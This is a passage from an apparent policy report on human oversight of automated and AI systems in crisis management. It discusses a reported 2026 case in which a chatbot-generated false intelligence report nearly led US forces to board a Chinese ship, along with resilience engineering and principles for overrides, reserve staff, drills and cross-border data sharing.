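Many of the screeners had also done the job before the tool existed, an advantage that may not last. Bainbridge warned that the successors of such first-generation supervisors would lack their skill. The study took place during ordinary work in one county, and the screeners still caught only some of the errors. No disaster was making every family's file look unusual at the same time. California's claims staff in 2020 could not have given each file as much attention as the screeners did.

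### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode in September in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to their sources, the intelligence report was false and an analyst had prepared it with AI.

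Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and circulated it, and commanders treated it like any other report. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and stopped the operation.

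Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that four people told CNN the military had moved towards intercepting the ship, and that two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that all four are anonymous. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions before publication. It later said it was committed to "rigorous verification" of intelligence, according to Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026).

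If the account is right, a false answer from a chatbot can get past an analyst and several layers of command, even when all of them have the authority to question it. The second use of AI probably made this easier, because commanders saw a document in a format they trusted, with nothing to indicate that a chatbot had supplied its main conclusion. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) contrasts them with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. Petrov, apparently unlike the commanders, knew that his information came from a machine.

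Keating calls the case an apparent textbook example of automation bias. It may be, but it is unclear whether the analyst had other evidence about the cargo and preferred the chatbot's answer, or had no independent way to check that answer. A warning about automation bias might help an analyst who had other evidence, but one who could not check the answer needed someone who could recognise the material on the manifest.

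The last check did work, but nobody has explained publicly what prompted it. It could have been a routine review, an expert's doubts or luck, and each would offer other agencies a different lesson. One case also cannot show how often such errors occur or how many people catch. Errors that a colleague corrects early, or that nobody discovers, do not make the news. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, but they gave no number to compare with the many reports that analysts write with AI.

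The case also doesn't prove that an analyst without AI would have done better. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who did not question where their information came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident while knowing less about the source. This is plausible, and an agency could test it by giving analysts the same manifest with and without a chatbot.

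### Who answers for the decision

There are reasons besides accuracy to keep a person involved. SAPEA argues that AI should not make choices between competing rights and interests, such as whom to evacuate first, because it cannot take part in the democratic debate about them. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that a human must remain answerable for some government decisions, however capable the machine becomes. On this view, a person may belong in the process even if the program alone would be right slightly more often.

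Engin and colleagues argue that the formal presence of a person is not enough to make a decision accountable. Green agrees, and fears that a nominal overseer mostly takes the blame. An official ordered to approve cases quickly cannot fairly be held responsible for the program's mistakes, but the person who bought the program or set the pace of approvals often can. Engin and colleagues also accept that refusing to use a capable system can fail the public, so the need for accountability does not justify slowing every decision to human speed.

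### No evidence yet on the right level of control

These studies do not show which emergency decisions need a person's approval, which need a supervisor who can intervene, and which a machine can take alone. SAPEA found a good deal of research on human control of weapons, automated vehicles and medical systems, but concluded that there appears to be no evidence yet on how much control is adequate for different uses in crisis management. It completed its review in less than six months, so it could have missed some studies. It also found that existing crisis tools do not consistently have a person in the loop and that nobody consistently tests such arrangements under stress.

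Agencies therefore have to guess what oversight is "commensurate" with the risk, as Article 14 requires. They can draw on related fields, but a controller watching a self-driving car can also see the road, while an official checking a damage map after an earthquake may have no independent information about the town. The evidence from the call screeners suggests that having such information matters more than what the person's role is called. Nobody has tested whether such information is still enough when half the phones are dead and the map shows 3,000 collapsed buildings.

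## Design principles for keeping people able to adapt

Agencies have to design automated systems now, before anyone has run the experiments that would show how much human control a crisis needs. The cases, and research on how organisations handle surprise, suggest eight principles. Some rest on good evidence, but others are matters of judgement that an agency should test in exercises before relying on them.

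### How organisations stretch or break

Every organisation has limited staff, money and time. David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, studies what happens when events push an organisation past these limits. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2018) calls a system brittle if its performance collapses at that point. A less brittle system brings in new resources, changes its methods or drops less important work, as a hospital does after an accident with many casualties. Woods calls this ability to stretch graceful extensibility.

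The warning sign is saturation, when a unit's current work leaves no capacity for the next event. A saturated organisation falls further behind as the trouble spreads, which happened to California's claims office in 2020. Woods describes two other ways to fail. Departments may do their own jobs well but make other departments' jobs harder, and people may keep using a familiar method after evidence suggests it no longer works.

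He also explains why spare capacity tends to disappear. Staff spot bottlenecks early and work around them. Their managers see the system working, overlook this effort, and cut the time and people that made it possible.

Woods helped to found the field of resilience engineering with the psychologist Erik Hollnagel. *RAG*, the epilogue to one of the field's books, defines resilience as the ability to adjust before, during or after a disturbance so that required operations continue. It names four abilities that make this possible: responding, monitoring, anticipating and learning. *Resilience Engineering and Indicators of Resilience* (Herrera, 2018) distinguishes monitoring, which looks for signs of what may happen soon, from anticipation, which considers how possible events and changes might affect the organisation. Counting accidents cannot measure these abilities, since an agency that has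 had none may have been lucky. Organisations therefore rate themselves on each ability, but few studies have tested whether those with high ratings do better in a crisis.

From the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few accidents. On an aircraft carrier, they found that when the pace picked up, decisions moved to whoever knew most about the problem, and that even the most junior sailor on deck could halt flight operations. The researchers chose these organisations for their good records, so it is hard to tell whether such habits produced them. Carriers also rehearse constantly, which a town's flood office cannot do.

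### From the case officer to the programmer

In a government office, adapting usually means using discretion. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in 1980 that front-line officials such as welfare workers in effect make policy, because no rule covers every case and they never have time to examine each one fully. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how this power moved to software designers when the Dutch student grants office automated its work. The office had to write down rules for choices it had previously left to its officials, and the designers ended up making the important ones.

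*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and settle about 90% of the 11 million tax returns people file each year. The engineers seem to have gained freedom since 2000, because small teams now propose many of the changes themselves.

In a shock, the officers who can see that a rule no longer fits have to rely on engineers who never see a case to change it. Zouridis and colleagues discuss research which found that computer systems had replaced conversations between front-line staff, lawyers and policymakers with reports and written instructions. An agency that wants to adapt quickly needs to restore some of those conversations, for example by having engineers sit with claims staff during a surge in claims.

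### When to leave AI out

SAPEA's guide for crisis managers lists four situations that call for something other than AI. AI should not settle moral trade-offs, because nobody can fully express the values at stake as numbers. It may give bad advice where local customs and conditions matter, especially if its training data came from another region. In a new kind of crisis, it has no relevant training data and cannot rethink the problem when the first approach fails. It also cannot build the trust that agencies and countries need to cooperate.

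The list gives sensible warnings, but they are hard to apply as a rule. Malawi's drought did not look like a new kind of crisis until the payment failed. People also make moral trade-offs long before an emergency, when they decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss, and keeping AI out of the control room does not remove that choice. A fixed rule, which the guide does not cover, can take as little account of local conditions as AI does.

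In *Framing the risks and opportunities of AI uses in crisis management* (Ellemers, Izdebski and colleagues, December 2025), the European Commission's Chief Scientific Advisors call for a formal assessment of the risks of AI tools in crisis management. According to SAPEA, the assessment should compare AI with the other options for each use and cover cybersecurity, the tools' own resilience and Europe's strategic autonomy. The summary published with SAPEA's review also lists an inventory of tools already in use, training in both AI and non-AI tools, and a return to the advisors' 2022 opinion on crisis management. The advisors also want people to remain at the centre of decisions, and agencies to consider what they give up by choosing AI.

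The last of these may be the most useful. Several failures had cheap remedies without AI, such as a household survey in Malawi, an off-site copy of South Korea's shared drive and a warning text written in advance in Valencia.

### State the conditions a system is valid for

Designers should write down, in measurable terms, the conditions under which a system works, and the agency should name a person to check them. SAPEA uses the term "operating decision domain" for the boundaries within which a machine may act under supervision. For Malawi's drought program, one such condition would have been that most farmers plant maize that takes at least 120 days to mature.

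The check has to use evidence other than the program's output. When the AI weather model trained without strong storms failed, its output gave no sign of trouble. No list of conditions will be complete. Woods observes that a system's limits change and that the people responsible tend to be overconfident about where those limits are. The agency should therefore also compare a sample of results with what happened. These checks cost money for surveys, instruments and staff, and they will sometimes flag a system that is working well.

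### Show partial and uncertain results in a usable form

A model with a missing input can often still produce some usable results, and its output should make clear which ones. At Fukushima, a map labelled "direction and approximate timing only, dose unknown" could have helped Namie's mayor choose an evacuation route.

When two reasonable methods give different results, officials should see both. SAPEA describes two rankings of Burkina Faso's communes by social vulnerability. One weighted its indicators according to theory, and the other derived the weights statistically from the same data. Many communes ranked among the most vulnerable by one method were among the least vulnerable by the other. An official who saw only one ranking would not know that where the aid went depended largely on the choice of method.

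Such displays take longer to read, and staff need practice to use them. The cases show that partial results can contain valuable information, but not that tired officials would use it well, so an agency should test its displays in exercises.

### Settle who may override, and on what grounds

An agency should decide in advance which officials can overrule the system, for what reasons and for how long. The reasons should be facts that the system lacks, such as a broken gauge or an evacuated town. Officials who act for a permitted reason and record it should not face discipline just because the decision turned out badly. Otherwise, following the system will always be safer for their careers. Allegheny County's call screeners are the best evidence that informed overrides can work, but the case for protecting officials rests mostly on judgement.

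The way the old Dutch student grants office treated students is a strong argument against discretion. Bovens and Zouridis report that the office gave women smaller grants because they could supposedly sew their own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education. An agency can reduce such unfairness by turning each justified exception into a temporary rule for everyone in the same position. Dutch law offers other safeguards, including a right to appeal to a court and published policies on how an office will use its discretion.

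Political pressure is harder to deal with. Publishing each major override, with the reason and the name of whoever requested it, would at least expose the pressure. It might also make officials reluctant to act, which is another reason to protect them.

Overrides can also make results worse. If a reviewer corrects a share *f* of the wrong results and spoils a share *b* of the right ones, review helps only when the program's error rate is above

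b / (f + b)

Suppose that reviewers with broad powers to override a program correct 50% of its errors and spoil 10% of its correct results. Their review does more good than harm only if the program is wrong more than about 17% of the time. Reviewers with narrower grounds for overriding it might correct just 30% of errors but spoil only 1% of correct results, so their review would be worthwhile if the program were wrong more than about 3% of the time. Broad powers become the better choice once the program is wrong more than about 31% of the time. An agency could therefore keep the grounds narrow in ordinary years and widen them when its checks show that errors have jumped. It can do this only if it records what happens after each override, including overrides that proved wrong.

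### Match approval to the time available

Requiring a person's approval makes sense only if that person can understand the recommendation, question it and still leave enough time for the action to work. The agency must also decide what happens if nobody reaches a decision.

| Time before the harm | What people do | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds or a few minutes | Choose the threshold beforehand | The machine acts |
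| Hours | Supervise, and stop or extend the action | A prepared warning goes out at a set deadline |
| Days or weeks | Approve each serious decision | Existing payments continue |

The calculation for seconds is firm, because even a half-minute delay would have used up the whole earthquake warning for people close to the epicentre in Türkiye. The other two rows are judgements. In Valencia, with a deadline in place, basic safety advice could have gone out while the committee was still arguing about confinement. For benefits, the safer default is usually to keep paying while someone checks.

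The drawback is that machines will sometimes act wrongly before anyone can stop them. Deadlines will cause some false alarms, and some continued payments will go to fraudsters.

### Keep reserve staff for exceptions

Fire commanders hold some crews in reserve during a large fire because crews requested only once the need is certain may arrive too late. Woods (2019) argues more generally that responding to surprise requires investment beforehand. Reserve staff look like waste in every year without a disaster, and whether they are worthwhile depends on what they cost and how much waiting they prevent.

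An invented benefits office shows how the calculation works. It rests on these assumptions:

- The office receives 10,000 claims a week. Its computer settles 77% of them, the Dutch child benefit figure, which leaves 2,300 for staff.
- It employs 100 officers, who each cost €60,000 a year and settle 25 claims a week, or 2,500 between them.
- Once in ten years, claims double for ten weeks and the share needing staff rises to 35%, or 7,000 claims a week.
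- An office without a reserve hires 100 people when the surge starts. They need nine months of training, as in California, and leave once the backlog has gone.
- A part-time reserve consists of 100 people with other government jobs who practise for two weeks a year. Their time, trainers and equipment cost €400,000 a year, and their pay while they help with the surge comes to another €2 million.

| | Hire during the surge | Part-time reserve | Full-time reserve |
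|---|---|---|---|
| Cost over ten years | €6.2m | €6.0m | €60m |
| Largest backlog | 45,000 claims | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Time until the backlog clears | 54 weeks | 17 weeks | 17 weeks |
| Total waiting time, all claimants | 1.7 million weeks | 0.2 million | 0.2 million |

The part-time reserve costs about as much as emergency hiring and removes 90% of the waiting. If the reservists worked at half the speed of regular staff, they would still remove about 70% of it, at a total cost of €7.7 million. If the surge came only once in 30 years, the reserve would cost €14 million over that period and hiring would cost €6.2 million. The difference is about €5 for each week of waiting avoided, which seems a low price when the person waiting has no income.

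A full-time reserve costs about €35 per week of waiting avoided and is much harder to justify, unless its members do useful work in quiet years, such as checking samples of automated decisions.

The example leaves out some difficulties. A pandemic could make the reservists ill, or their own departments might need them. Doubling the staff would also not be enough for a surge like California's, where claims rose eightfold. This office would then receive 28,000 claims a week, and the doubled staff could settle only 5,000. It would also need simpler rules, prepared in advance, for which checks to drop and which to keep.

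### Practise without the system

Some companies that run large digital services deliberately cause small failures, even at busy times. Woods explains that their engineers learn to recognise problems, coordinate and decide which functions to save first. They practise general skills as well as particular repairs because they don't expect the next failure to resemble the last. Government offices could similarly switch off the claims software in one branch for a day, or have forecasters prepare a forecast without the AI model.

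Bainbridge's point that unused skills fade supports such practice, and SAPEA extends it to language models. Relying too much on these models can erode analysts' critical thinking, and officials who routinely hand over hard choices may get worse at making them. There is much less evidence on how often people need to practise.

A drill slows the service and can cause a real failure, so an agency should start drills where mistakes do little harm. The fallback can be simple, like the phones and web forms of South Korea's disease control agency.

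### Review and compensate quickly

Some automated decisions will be wrong even with good preparation, so people need a fast way to reverse them. Bovens and Zouridis note that Dutch agencies must offer an objection procedure, and that people can go to an administrative court without a lawyer. But a court may not be able to help if the rule itself no longer fits the situation. Zouridis and colleagues point out that rules detailed enough for a computer also leave judges little discretion.

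Errors can also spread from one agency to another. The Dutch tax office's decision on a person's income goes into a national database, which other agencies use for means-tested payments. One wrong figure could therefore make someone lose several benefits, so the agency that corrects it should make sure the others correct it too.

For an urgent claim, an agency could make a provisional payment within days and recover the money later if the claim fails. It would not recover all of it, as California's experience with impostors shows, but slow review also harms people who did nothing wrong.

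A review should also find out why the system failed. The digital companies that Woods describes examine each incident without blaming anyone, because staff are more likely to report mistakes if they do not fear punishment. This approach seems right for honest errors, though the evidence comes mainly from case studies. A blame-free review should not stop a court from examining negligence, as in Valencia.

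### Agree on data and authority across borders

Neighbouring countries should agree before a crisis on what data they will share, in what format, and who can act on it. In ALLEA's *Academies Encourage the European Commission to Adopt a Careful and Ethical Approach*, Tina Comes, who chaired SAPEA's working group, says that crises cross borders, but each country manages its own data to its own standards, and AI cannot easily overcome these differences. The academies propose a European framework with common standards and agreed procedures for sharing data.

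Common formats will not help if governments refuse to share information. *Picking up the pieces* (Jörden, 2024) describes how this happened within one country, Britain, during the pandemic. Britain had an online platform for emergency services to exchange information, and an international index had ranked it second in the world for pandemic preparedness. But the central government feared leaks and withheld its worst-case estimates of infections and deaths from local responders. A chief constable chairing a meeting about what to do with the dead could not find out how many deaths to expect. Some officials searched Google or built their own models.

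Jörden relies largely on accounts that she and her colleagues gathered from local responders, who naturally saw the harm of secrecy more clearly than the risk of a leak. Still, an agreement made beforehand could have dealt with that risk by naming the people in each area who would receive confidential estimates. An agreement between countries would also require governments to give up some control over their data and to pay to keep systems compatible, even in years without a crisis.

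An agreement on authority needs to cover how an emergency measure ends as well as how it begins. Europe's volcanic ash rule in 2010 covered closing airspace but not reopening it. In such an agreement, governments could name a body to propose a new limit, set a deadline for its first proposal and decide whose approval it needs. This principle is based more on such cases than on any test of agreements, but governments could start testing one cheaply with a joint exercise.
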